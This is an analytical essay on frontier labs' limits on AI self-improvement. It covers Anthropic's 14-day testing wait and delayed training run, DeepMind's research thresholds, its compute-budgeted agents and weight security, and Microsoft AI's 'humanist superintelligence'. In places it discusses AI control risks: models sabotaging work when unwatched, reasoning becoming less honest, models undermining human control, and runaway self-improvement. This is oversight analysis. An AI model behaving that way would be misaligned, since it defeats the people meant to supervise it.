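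annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, had proposed such a rule on 11 November. The lab would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a checkpoint's exact weights, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The auditor would know when the clock started and could later confirm which model the lab had used. The period might start at 10 days and rise towards 90, since some problems, such as the behaviour of large swarms of agents, take longer to find. annawang's rule would also forbid ordinary internal use, while Anthropic's forbids only research on capabilities.

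Anthropic decides all of these points for itself. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may grow longer. He hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time. The newest version of the Responsible Scaling Policy listed on the company's website took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026), so the wait isn't yet part of its main safety policy.

### The longer wait Amodei wants in law

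Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period for all frontier companies. It would apply to a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" and last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The waiting period is one of his five principles for US legislation. The others are mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a power to block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities.

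The legal version differs from Anthropic's in length, and it would also let an agency control the duration and prevent a company from dropping the rule when it became inconvenient. Amodei chose a wait because self-improvement comes in degrees. AI companies have for years used models to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, and a law against all of that would forbid a lot of harmless work. A wait avoids having to list which research tasks AI may do.

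But a wait of any length slows AI development without limiting how autonomous it can become. If a future Claude could design and train its successor without people, it could begin on day 15 under the 14-day rule, or on day 91 under a 90-day rule. Amodei accurately describes the wait as a speed limit. But it would help to prevent full RSI, as he claims, only if people used the extra days to discover that the model should not proceed, and then had the power to stop it.

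### How much of a development cycle a wait takes

Whether 14 days is a long time depends on how often new models arrive. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. This list omits Opus 4.1, a smaller update from August 2025. The wait would start when a model finishes training, so the gaps between announcements only approximate the time between one model's wait and the next.

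| Cycle | Length in days | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 | 186 | 8% | 32% | 48% |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 73 | 19% | 82% | 123% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 61 | 23% | 98% | 148% |
| The 61-day cycle at twice the speed | 30.5 | 46% | 197% | 295% |

A 14-day wait takes up about a quarter of the 61-day cycle. A 60-day wait takes up nearly all of it, so each model would become available for capabilities research just as its successor finished training, and Anthropic's researchers would always work one generation behind. With a 90-day wait, they would be one or two generations behind.

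If research ran twice as fast and the cycle shrank to match, the wait would take up twice as large a share of each cycle. The main attraction of a wait measured in days is that its share grows as AI speeds up research, without anyone having to measure the speed-up, which Anthropic and METR have found hard to do. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing the wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor.

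### When the previous model fills the time

A wait that takes up a quarter of the cycle doesn't slow research by a quarter, because researchers keep working with the previous model. The delay depends on how much better the new one is:

delay = length of the wait × (1 − research speed with the old model ÷ research speed with the new model)

Suppose the old model makes research 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model would make it twice as fast. In 14 days with the old model, the researchers do as much as they could have done in 11.2 days with the new one, so they lose 2.8 days. Under the same assumptions, they would lose 12 days in a 60-day wait and 18 days in a 90-day wait.

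If the new model would make research 10 times as fast, the 14-day wait would delay the work by 11.8 days, and a 60-day wait would delay it by about 50. The delay is small when a new model is much like the last and grows with the size of the improvement. Large improvements are also when people most need time to examine the model. If the next step needs an ability that only the new model has, the work is delayed by the full wait. The rule adds no delay when researchers are already waiting for a training run to finish or for chips to become free.

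The formula covers one generation of models. Over several generations the delays add up, and each late model also delays the next. Gould and Bostock used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the group's modelling to estimate delays to earlier milestones. If companies kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

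These two analyses use the same modelling, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and Lifland warns that the uncertainty is high. Lifland also applied the longer wait to every small improvement in a model, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal. But the conclusion doesn't depend on these details. In September, Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but by these estimates even the wait he wants required by law would gain only a few months.

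As well as causing delay, a wait gives staff time to test a model before it writes the code and designs the experiments that shape its successor. If they find on day 9 that it sabotages work when nobody is watching, it will not yet have worked on that research. Two weeks is probably long enough to find obvious faults but not subtle ones. Lifland also sees value in the practice, since a company that has tried a short wait will know more about how to run a long one.

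### The delayed training run

In the November essay, Anthropic also announced that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

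Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It separately held back the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it tested that model further and strengthened its monitoring. The six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic had not begun to train, and customers kept the models they already had. Johnson's article conflates the three measures and describes them all as a postponed release.

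Research and development also continued during the six-week postponement. Lifland therefore estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is short because a run that starts in January can include everything the researchers learned in December, which makes the resulting model better.

Amodei, by contrast, wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" among US companies that are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Commercially, he is probably right, since a product released six weeks late earns nothing in those weeks and customers may go elsewhere. But if research loses only a few days, the company's technical lead shrinks by only a few days too.

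Moving staff may slow capabilities work more than the delays do. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and safeguards from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, the teams that do most to advance its models. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Unlike postponing a run, this removes people who would otherwise have spent the six weeks improving the next model. Some of the security work is also slow and unglamorous. For example, Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that Anthropic is replacing other suppliers' software with its own code to make the weights harder to steal. How much all this slows the company depends on how long people stay in their new jobs and how much of their old work Claude can take over.

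### Why Anthropic's own wait is so short

Häggström, a mathematician, finds the 14-day offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where nobody can stop it. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, the rule would delay that point by only 84 days (6 × 14). Gould and Bostock's figure is lower, at 37 days, because work with the previous model continues during the wait. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do, and that Amodei should therefore adopt the longer wait now.

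Amodei replied that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The article attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to commercial pressure. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and investors expect new models.

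Competitive pressure helps explain why Anthropic chose a short wait, but it is a weaker justification for one. If successive models are fairly similar, a 60-day wait loses only about 12 days of research per generation in the example above. If each new model is a leap, the wait loses far more research, but two weeks is then also far too short to examine the model. Competition is a stronger reason for a short wait over many generations, because the lost days add up and rivals who don't wait catch up. But Anthropic could have chosen 30 days for its next model and reviewed the rule afterwards. Trying a longer wait would also have taught it more about the rule it wants everyone to follow.

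### Whether Anthropic could drop it

Anthropic can end the wait whenever it likes. Karpf (2026) made this objection to the September proposals in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He expected Anthropic to revise them "if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way". In early 2026, competition led the company to loosen its promise to pause training, which gives his prediction some support.

Anthropic can fairly call its 14-day wait an experiment, since nobody knows how well the new rule will work, and it would look foolish if it bound itself to a badly drafted rule for ten years. But it could have promised to keep the wait for its next three frontier models, or to give public notice before using an exception. Either promise would have left room to learn and made it harder to abandon the rule quietly.

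Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators can make a company keep its promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors and can impose fines. Without such backing, he expects evaluators to be paid by the industry or to leave for better-paid jobs in it. METR's unpaid assessment of Anthropic's research speed suggests that access can be useful even without that backing. But Karpf is right that an evaluator who finds a breach can only report it. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to accept evaluators, which would answer part of his objection.

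### Whether pacing suits the leader

If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Karpf complains that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which he thought was winning the race. Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors (Fortune, 2026). Many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies with low revenue or cheap training runs.

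Those exemptions help small firms more than they help Anthropic's closest rivals. The effect on the rivals depends on how a law defines "significantly greater capabilities". If it means greater than the best model in the field, the leader does most of the waiting and the others can catch up. If it means greater than the same company's previous model, every lab waits for about as long and their ranking is likely to stay the same. Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by supporting the first definition.

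Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the measures. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead so that other companies will copy its safety practices, which he calls a race to the top, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. This would be worthwhile if Anthropic's practices were enough to make superintelligence safe, but Mowshowitz thinks they fall far short. Amodei admits in a footnote that a company can also set an example from second place, though less powerfully. That makes it harder to defend a short wait on the grounds that Anthropic must stay ahead.

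### Howard's rule

A much stricter rule had been suggested in June. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard opposes slowing down self-improvement and would prefer to open it to as many people as possible. But he argued that, to be consistent, a lab that has the best model and says the world should slow down ought to stop itself from using that model for such work.

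Howard's ban would last as long as the model remained the best. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would go without its best model for about 90 days instead of 14, or for less than 90 if rivals used the model to catch up sooner. The rule would take away the leader's main advantage, which answers the charge that pacing protects the leader.

The frontier could still advance under Howard's rule, although he says that "by definition" it would not. A rival could use the best model to build a better one. The rival would then become the leader and have to stop using its new model, while the lab it had overtaken could start using it. Labs could keep taking turns in the lead this way, and the leader could go on improving its models with an older one. A lab might also keep its strongest model off the public rankings to escape the ban.

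Giving everyone access is also risky. Anthropic paused its general releases because it could not yet detect misuse well enough, and Howard's rule would require it to offer the same models to its competitors, some of which may be less careful. A company could adopt the first half of his rule without the second, as Anthropic does during its two-week wait for each new model.

### The wait and the delay under the five questions

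For 14 days, the wait prevents Anthropic from using a new model to help build the next one, and the delay rules out one training run before January. Neither rules out automated AI research or full RSI, although Amodei argues that no company should attempt full RSI.

Anthropic decides whether a model advances the frontier, when training has ended, and which research aims at capabilities. In January it will also judge whether its safety work has progressed enough for pretraining to begin. Constantin notes that the wait came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. But the rule applies to each new frontier model, regardless of how fast research is moving.

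The company could presumably have started its training run in November, so it did hold back. It gave up some weeks of future revenue and moved valuable staff. Investors did not seem to mind, as the shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's price is weak evidence of what the decision will cost. Anthropic may not have given up anything for the 14-day wait yet, because the wait applies only once it finishes training another model that advances the frontier.

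Embedded evaluators give outsiders a better chance of checking these measures than they had with OpenAI's pauses. An evaluator with an employee's access could look up when a training run ended and which model the researchers used over the next 14 days. The public would still depend on Anthropic to let the evaluators publish their findings.

The first test comes in January. By then, Anthropic will have spent at least six weeks on security and alignment, and its rivals will have had that time to catch up. If Anthropic starts the run on time, outsiders will need to know what standard it applied to tell whether it finished the work or had waited as long as it was willing to. A second extension would be stronger evidence of restraint than the first delay, because Anthropic has already told investors to expect a January start.

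## Google DeepMind's statements on AI that improves AI

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, gives its purpose on its website as "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". In May 2025, five months before OpenAI announced its 2028 target, Google DeepMind reported that its AI had sped up the training of its own models. Its leaders have since credited AI with a much larger part in building AI, but they have not given figures to show how large.

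### AlphaEvolve

The system behind the 2025 result was AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves computer programs by trial and error. A person gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and supplies a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then takes some of its best earlier attempts from a database and shows them to Gemini, Google's family of language models, which proposes changes to the code. The scoring program runs and scores each new version. Promising versions go into the database, where Gemini can build on them in later rounds.

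If the task is to sort a million numbers quickly, a program that gets the order wrong scores zero, however fast it is. A correct program that runs 2% faster is kept, and Gemini may later combine its technique with one from another program. Most proposals can be useless without doing harm, because the scorer discards them.

DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel, a small piece of low-level code, that multiplies large matrices while Gemini is training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the matrices into blocks, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide.

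A kernel that runs 23% faster takes 81% as long (1 ÷ 1.23), a saving of 19%. If that saving shortened the whole run by 1%, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of the run, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than about 5%.

Gemini helped make Gemini cheaper to train through AlphaEvolve, so in a literal sense AI had improved AI. But people chose the kernel to optimize, wrote the program that scored the answers and decided to use the result, which makes AlphaEvolve a tool for researchers. It also works only on problems where a computer can score the answer, so it can't choose what to study.

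If tools like this worked well on most problems, algorithms in general should be improving faster. METR's August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation. METR had expected to find some and calls its absence "somewhat of a puzzle", given how many such gains the labs have announced. Secrecy could explain part of it, since a lab that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason not to publish it, but outsiders then have to rely on the lab's own claim about the gain.

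### What the lab's new head credited to self-improvement

Koray Kavukcuoglu began leading Google DeepMind in August 2026. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that, in an interview the Financial Times published on 29 November, he attributed Gemini's recent capability gains and more frequent releases to advances in recursive self-improvement. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports the slightly weaker claim that self-improvement was a major factor.

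Kavukcuoglu was talking about partial self-improvement. Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems now help researchers design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug the next model. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs on its own.

Google gave no numbers to support the claim, and Radar Digital notes that it has not disclosed how much of the improvement in recent models comes from automated research. The visible evidence is the release of four Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) between 13 October and 18 November. That is fast, but the models differ in how they trade speed against depth, and all four could come from a single advance.

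Qué!'s *Google lo admite* (2026) lists Google's own chips and $205 billion of investment alongside self-improvement as reasons for Gemini 4's progress. Gemini's management also changed. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* reported that on the day Google named the executive who would build Gemini 4, both of Gemini's co-leads left to found a company. A new head can speed up releases by deciding to ship more often. Kavukcuoglu may well be right about self-improvement, but nobody outside Google can separate its effect from those of money, chips and management.

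Google says AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. These figures cover all of Google, where most code has nothing to do with training models, and they are as poor a guide to productivity as Anthropic's figure of 80%. The Decoder adds that some DeepMind employees may use Anthropic's Claude Code, so some of the AI that improves Gemini may be Claude rather than Gemini itself.

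### Agents with their own computing budget

Ten days before the Financial Times interview, Kavukcuoglu gave a more specific account on the lab's podcast. Google DeepMind (2026) published the episode on 19 November and listed recursive self-improvement among its topics. Kavukcuoglu said AI agents already control part of the computing power set aside for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. He also said the lab was still far from a complete loop, in which AI develops each new generation of AI without people.

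Faisal (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* that the agents decide which experiments to run, manage the budget and carry out the work. If that is accurate, DeepMind has given AI some of the "decide" phase of research, which OpenAI's figures suggest OpenAI's agents hardly touch. The size of the change depends on the share of computing power the agents get, which Google has not disclosed. Agents that used 1% of it to test variations on a person's question would be useful assistants, but agents that used half of it on their own questions would be directing a large part of the lab's research.

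A fixed budget can also be a good way to keep control. The agents can't spend more than people give them, and the lab can cut the budget if the results are poor or strange. Faisal reports that the agents' reasoning stays visible to humans. This is reassuring as long as the reasoning is honest and somebody reads it, but OpenAI has found that its newest models' reasoning is becoming less honest.

Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Google does not intend to abandon human supervision completely. This is the closest he came to stating a limit, but a lab could cut its supervision by 90% without abandoning it completely. The statement also doesn't clearly exclude full RSI, since people could still be watching an AI that no longer needed their help.

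DeepMind's best-known contributions to science, such as the protein-folding system AlphaFold, came from AI built for one purpose. According to Faisal's account of the same podcast episode, the lab now relies on a single general-purpose algorithm for both science and products, which would make it harder to pursue cures without also pursuing an AI that can do AI research. But this account seems too sweeping, since the podcast's 11 November episode was about AlphaGenome 2, a specialised model that reads DNA. DeepMind still builds AI for particular scientific problems, so it can deliver some of the benefits it promises humanity whether or not it automates its own research.

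### Hassabis on closing the loop

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and was still its chief executive in July 2026, has treated self-improvement as an open question. At Google's developer conference in May 2025, days after the AlphaEvolve announcement, an interviewer asked whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Partly joking, Hassabis said he was not, or at least not an uncontrolled one, which left room for a controlled one.

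At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said it remained to be seen whether the self-improvement loop could run without a human. He expected automation to be easier in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, than in the natural sciences, where someone may have to run an experiment. He also thought a self-improving system would carry risks, and said he would prefer a somewhat slower pace, which would require coordination.

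Later in 2026, at Google I/O, he told developers that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Particle.news' *DeepMind Says We Are on the Foothills of the Singularity* explains that he uses the phrase for the possible arrival of full artificial general intelligence, which he gives about a 50% chance by 2030. He had given much the same odds in Davos, in less dramatic language. In September he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

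In these statements, Hassabis says he doesn't know whether the loop can close without people, thinks it would be risky if it did, and would like everyone to go more slowly. These views are cautious and consistent, but he doesn't say in any of the statements that people must stay in the loop or that DeepMind would refuse to close it. In Davos he described the loop as something all the labs were working on.

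Hassabis's views are also weaker evidence about the lab's plans now that Kavukcuoglu leads it. Even before the change, Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over Google's military contracts, said that Hassabis lacked the consistent internal presence that rival chief executives seemed to have. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported the remark and noted that Hassabis had published his own AI safety framework the week before. One departing critic's remark is weak evidence of how a large lab works, but what a founder says in public can differ from what the staff do.

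### Superintelligence without the loop

A DeepMind report gives a reason to worry even if AI never fully automates its own improvement. In June 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, the theorist Marcus Hutter and colleagues published *From AGI to ASI*, a 57-page study of what would follow once AI matched people in all areas. According to 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), the study's central claim is that superintelligence would arrive even if models never rose above human level, provided that computing power kept growing. If a lab could run 1,000 copies of a human-level AI and the number grew tenfold each year, it would have 100 million copies after five years.

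The number of AI copies could grow tenfold a year without any copy designing a better AI. If 10,000 people supervised 100 million copies, each person would be responsible for 10,000 AI workers. A promise to keep people involved in AI research would therefore not be enough to keep them in charge of it, because the number of supervisors doesn't grow that fast. The study also describes six obstacles that could slow the process.

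Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) are more optimistic. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, written for the DeepMind Institute, the lab's venue for essays on the effects of AI, they argue that the next intelligence explosion will be social, like earlier great transitions in the history of life. General intelligence may come from societies of agents that can do more together than any one model, and people will have to learn to govern these societies and live within them. This gives people a continuing role, but it is a prediction and a hope. Google has not promised to design its research to preserve that role.

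### The two research thresholds

*Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out Google DeepMind's rules on severe risks. The company first published the policy in May 2024, and the newest version on its website in late July was 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. The policy defines Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Two of these levels concern AI research.

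A model reaches the *acceleration level* when its use in AI development has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the *automation level* when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost as the team.

A model meets the definition of the acceleration level only after the lab has used it and progress has sped up. Google tries to correct for this with "alert thresholds", which are meant to give a warning before a model reaches that level. The definition also contains no number, whereas Anthropic's threshold specifies a doubling. Nor does it specify which historical period to use for comparison. If progress became 20% faster every year, it would be 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier but 1.7 times as fast as three years earlier, so whether the acceleration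 counted as substantial would depend on which year Google chose.

The automation level is hard to reach. Read literally, "any team" means that a model falls short if even one capabilities team at Google does something the model can't. The cost condition makes it harder still. If a team costs $10 million a year and AI could do all its work for $30 million, the model would not have reached the level, though Google might willingly pay three times as much for research that runs around the clock. METR objected that research could speed up dramatically before a model met Anthropic's early threshold, and the same objection applies here.

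Google assesses models with what it calls early warning evaluations, and for these two levels it may also consider its own progress. It reasonably argues that no outsider is likely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research with Gemini, so its own experience is the best evidence available. By contrast, an outsider seeking a biological weapon might put far more effort into getting dangerous help from a model than Google's testers did.

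Kavukcuoglu's remarks in November are evidence about the acceleration level. He said that AI had helped to develop Gemini and that progress had become faster as a result, which meets every part of the definition except "substantially". His remarks could still be consistent with a finding of no substantial acceleration if self-improvement was a major factor in a modest acceleration. But it would be awkward for a company to credit self-improvement with a leap in quality in a newspaper interview and then find no substantial acceleration in its own safety review.

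The most recent full assessment I can compare this with is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, from November 2025. It covered machine learning research as one of its risk areas, and Google judged that the model had reached neither level. The report predates Gemini 4, so it can't show whether the models of autumn 2026 have reached either one.

The timing of the tests is another weakness. Google commits to a full assessment before a new frontier model's first *external* release, but a model can do a great deal of AI research before then. Google says it also manages risk throughout development, on various versions of a model and "as appropriate", but that lets it choose when to do so.

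### What Google must do when a model reaches a level

Google has two kinds of precaution. Deployment mitigations include limiting a model's tools and monitoring and auditing what it does. Security mitigations keep anyone from stealing or altering the model's weights.

When a model reaches either research level, Google must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must accept the safety case before Google releases the model or puts it to "high-risk" use inside the company. "Further development" does not require this approval, so Google could keep training the model and its successors even if the safety case failed.

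The safety case requirement restricts automated AI research only if Google counts that research as high-risk use rather than development. An agent that designs experiments for the next Gemini fits both descriptions, because it is used inside the company and is also developing AI. If Google counts this work as high-risk use, the agents would have to stop until somebody had shown that they were safe enough. Counting it as development would exempt the very activity that the threshold is about.

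The rule on internal use is an improvement. Until September 2025, Google DeepMind's safety case reviews covered only external launches. That month, the company extended them to large-scale internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the April text, the criterion is high risk instead of large scale. Risk is the better criterion because a small deployment with access to the training code could do more damage than a large one that answers emails, though a deployment's risk is easier to dispute than its size.

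Security is the only precaution that could halt development. Taken alone, it would require Google to stop developing a model at one of the research levels if the model's weights were not well enough protected. For the acceleration level, Google recommends security level 3 on a scale based on one by RAND, a research institute, with measures to prevent any single person from accessing the weights. For the automation level, it recommends level 4, which also isolates the weights and hardens the data centres.

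Google can proceed without the security it recommends in two cases. It may decide that its security is adequate because it matches or exceeds what other companies apply to similar models, or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Under the first exception, Google needs less security if other companies have less. For example, if Gemini reached the automation level while Google had only level 3 security and its closest rival had less, Google could proceed despite falling short of its own recommendation.

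Google defends this by arguing that security at the automation level helps society only if the whole field adopts it. That is partly true, since thieves will target the company with the weakest security. But each theft also puts another copy of a dangerous model into the world, so strong security at Google is worth having even if other companies' security is weak.

In explaining level 4, Google warns that someone, possibly an AI, with such a model and enough computing power could soon reach far stronger capabilities, and that this "could be catastrophic" if there were no defence against rapidly improving and potentially superhuman systems. Yet Google concludes only that the weights need exceptional protection. If nobody could defend against such a system after a theft, Google also has to show that it can control the system, but it doesn't make continued development depend on showing that.

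A lower threshold, more closely related to the problem of control, applies when a model is stealthy enough, and understands its situation well enough, that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that Google added such "tracked" levels in April to catch significant risks before they become critical. Once a model reaches this level, Google assesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if internal use would otherwise be too dangerous. Here also, the conditions on deployment don't apply to further development.

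The framework contains no target date for automating research, no waiting period before a new model may work on the next, and no scheduled pause. Radar Digital's account of Kavukcuoglu's interviews mentions none of these either. Their absence is weak evidence about Google DeepMind's plans, because the lab may have an unpublished target date and may test its models for months before using them, even without a required waiting period.

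### Money, rivals and an earlier promise

Google has a strong financial reason to keep pursuing AI that improves AI. *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* reports that DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's enormous spending on AI at a summit in Berkeley in August 2026. Sekhon acknowledged that current revenues don't support that spending and warned of an "air pocket", a period of costs without returns.

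Investors might not need full RSI, since a large speed-up under human direction might pay for the chips. But Google's safety reviewers are in a difficult position, because a model would reach the acceleration level, and so count as dangerous, just as it began to do what the company had been spending money on. In July, Axios' sources described burnout from feeling one step behind competitors, which also makes it harder for people to stop.

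Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating safety commitments it had made at an international AI summit in Seoul the year before. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The timing of a document is a much smaller matter than halting a training run, but the delay came while Google was hurrying to release a competitive model.

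### How much the thresholds and the statements bind

Under the thresholds, Google can't release a model with advanced research abilities, or use it internally in high-risk ways, until a safety case has passed. Google has to stop developing the model only if the model's security is inadequate, and even then Google allows itself exceptions. The thresholds forbid neither automated AI research nor full RSI. Hassabis's statements are less restrictive, since he said only that he would prefer a slower pace and worries about the risks. Kavukcuoglu's promise not to completely give up supervision rules out only research with no supervision at all.

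Google decides whether a model has reached a level, whether a use is high-risk, and whether the safety case is good enough. It may involve outside experts and governments "where appropriate". Google reviews the framework at least once a year and expects it to "evolve substantially", so it can change the levels as its models approach them. Hassabis's preference depends instead on coordination with other labs, which DeepMind can't bring about alone.

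No public evidence suggests that Google has yet given up a release or a training run because of either research level. This may be because its models have not reached those levels, in which case it has not had to give up anything. The security work may have been expensive, but Google would want to protect its most valuable models from theft anyway.

Outsiders can check less about Google DeepMind than about OpenAI or Anthropic. OpenAI has published the hours its agents run, and Anthropic let METR examine its records for eleven weeks. There is no public figure even for the share of computing power that DeepMind's agents use. Google "aims" to inform the relevant government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This commitment has some value, but it would not cover a model whose risks Google considered mitigated.

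Gemini 4 could be the first real test of the acceleration level. If Google concludes that self-improvement has not substantially accelerated its progress, it could publish the measurements behind that conclusion and explain how they fit with what Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times. If it concludes that the level has been reached, then under its own policy it should make a safety case covering the agents' high-risk work, and either adopt level 3 security or explain why weaker security is enough.

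## Microsoft AI's refusal of unbounded self-improvement

Google DeepMind's rules let most of its research on self-improving AI continue. Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models, instead began by describing a kind of AI it did not want to build. Its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, co-founded DeepMind and later ran the start-up Inflection AI. On 6 November 2025 he announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence, and explained the idea in the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*.

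### What the essay rejects and promises

Suleyman defines humanist superintelligence as very advanced AI that always serves people. He contrasts it with "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". Microsoft's systems would be controllable and subordinate to people, work within limits, and "tend towards the domain specific". His examples are an AI companion for everyone, expert medical diagnosis, and cheap clean energy.

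He wants narrower systems because nobody he has met can explain how to contain an AI that keeps getting smarter than people. An AI that reads X-rays gives its makers less to contain than one that can do anything. This is a sensible way to reduce the risk, but it works only if the systems stay narrow, and the essay's examples suggest that they may not. A companion that helps people learn, work and cope with daily life needs to be about as general as a chatbot. A narrow product can also depend on a general model. The medical example, MAI-DxO, is an orchestrator, a program that directs other models, and it got its best results in 2025 when directing o3, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

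Microsoft AI's promise to stay domain-specific does not rule out automated AI research, because AI research is itself a domain. A system that was superhuman only at designing and training models would literally be domain-specific, and it would be the most direct route to runaway self-improvement. The restrictions on autonomy would have to rule it out, and whether they do depends on what Suleyman means by "unbounded".

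### What "unbounded" excludes

Suleyman gave several interviews to accompany the essay. In Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, he discussed the difficulty of deciding when to let AI systems learn on their own. He said performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement (RSI), and added that "we are also pursuing RSI, and we should".

This contradicts the essay only if all self-improvement is unbounded. Suleyman presumably wants self-improvement with bounds, and a second article, *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, gives some idea of what those bounds are. There he says he wants to avoid at all costs "an unbounded entity with total autonomy", and he rejects a system that can "endlessly improve and run away with itself" in pursuit of whatever purpose it arrives at. The essay objects to *high degrees*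 of autonomy and the article to *total* autonomy. Many plausible ways of automating AI research fall between the two.

| Design | High autonomy? | Total autonomy? | Does the refusal exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed tuning: AI speeds up the training code and engineers read every change | No | No | No |
| Approved research: AI runs the research and people approve each new model | Yes | No | By the essay's wording, but not by the article's |
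| Closed loop: AI trains its own successors and nobody approves them | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless some other bound counts |

Reviewed tuning is the easy case because an engineer can stop any change by rejecting it, and the AI does not help decide what the next model is for. Labs have worked this way for years, so if Suleyman meant only this by RSI, his comment to Axios was unremarkable.

Research in which people approve each new model is much harder to classify as bounded or unbounded. The AI would choose the experiments, write the code, train a candidate model and present the results, and people would accept or reject the candidate. A series of bounded steps may itself be unbounded. Suppose a lab approves a new model every two weeks, or 26 a year, and each makes the lab's research 10% more productive. After a year, research would be about 12 times as productive (1.1²⁶ ≈ 11.9), although nobody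 would have approved a twelvefold increase.

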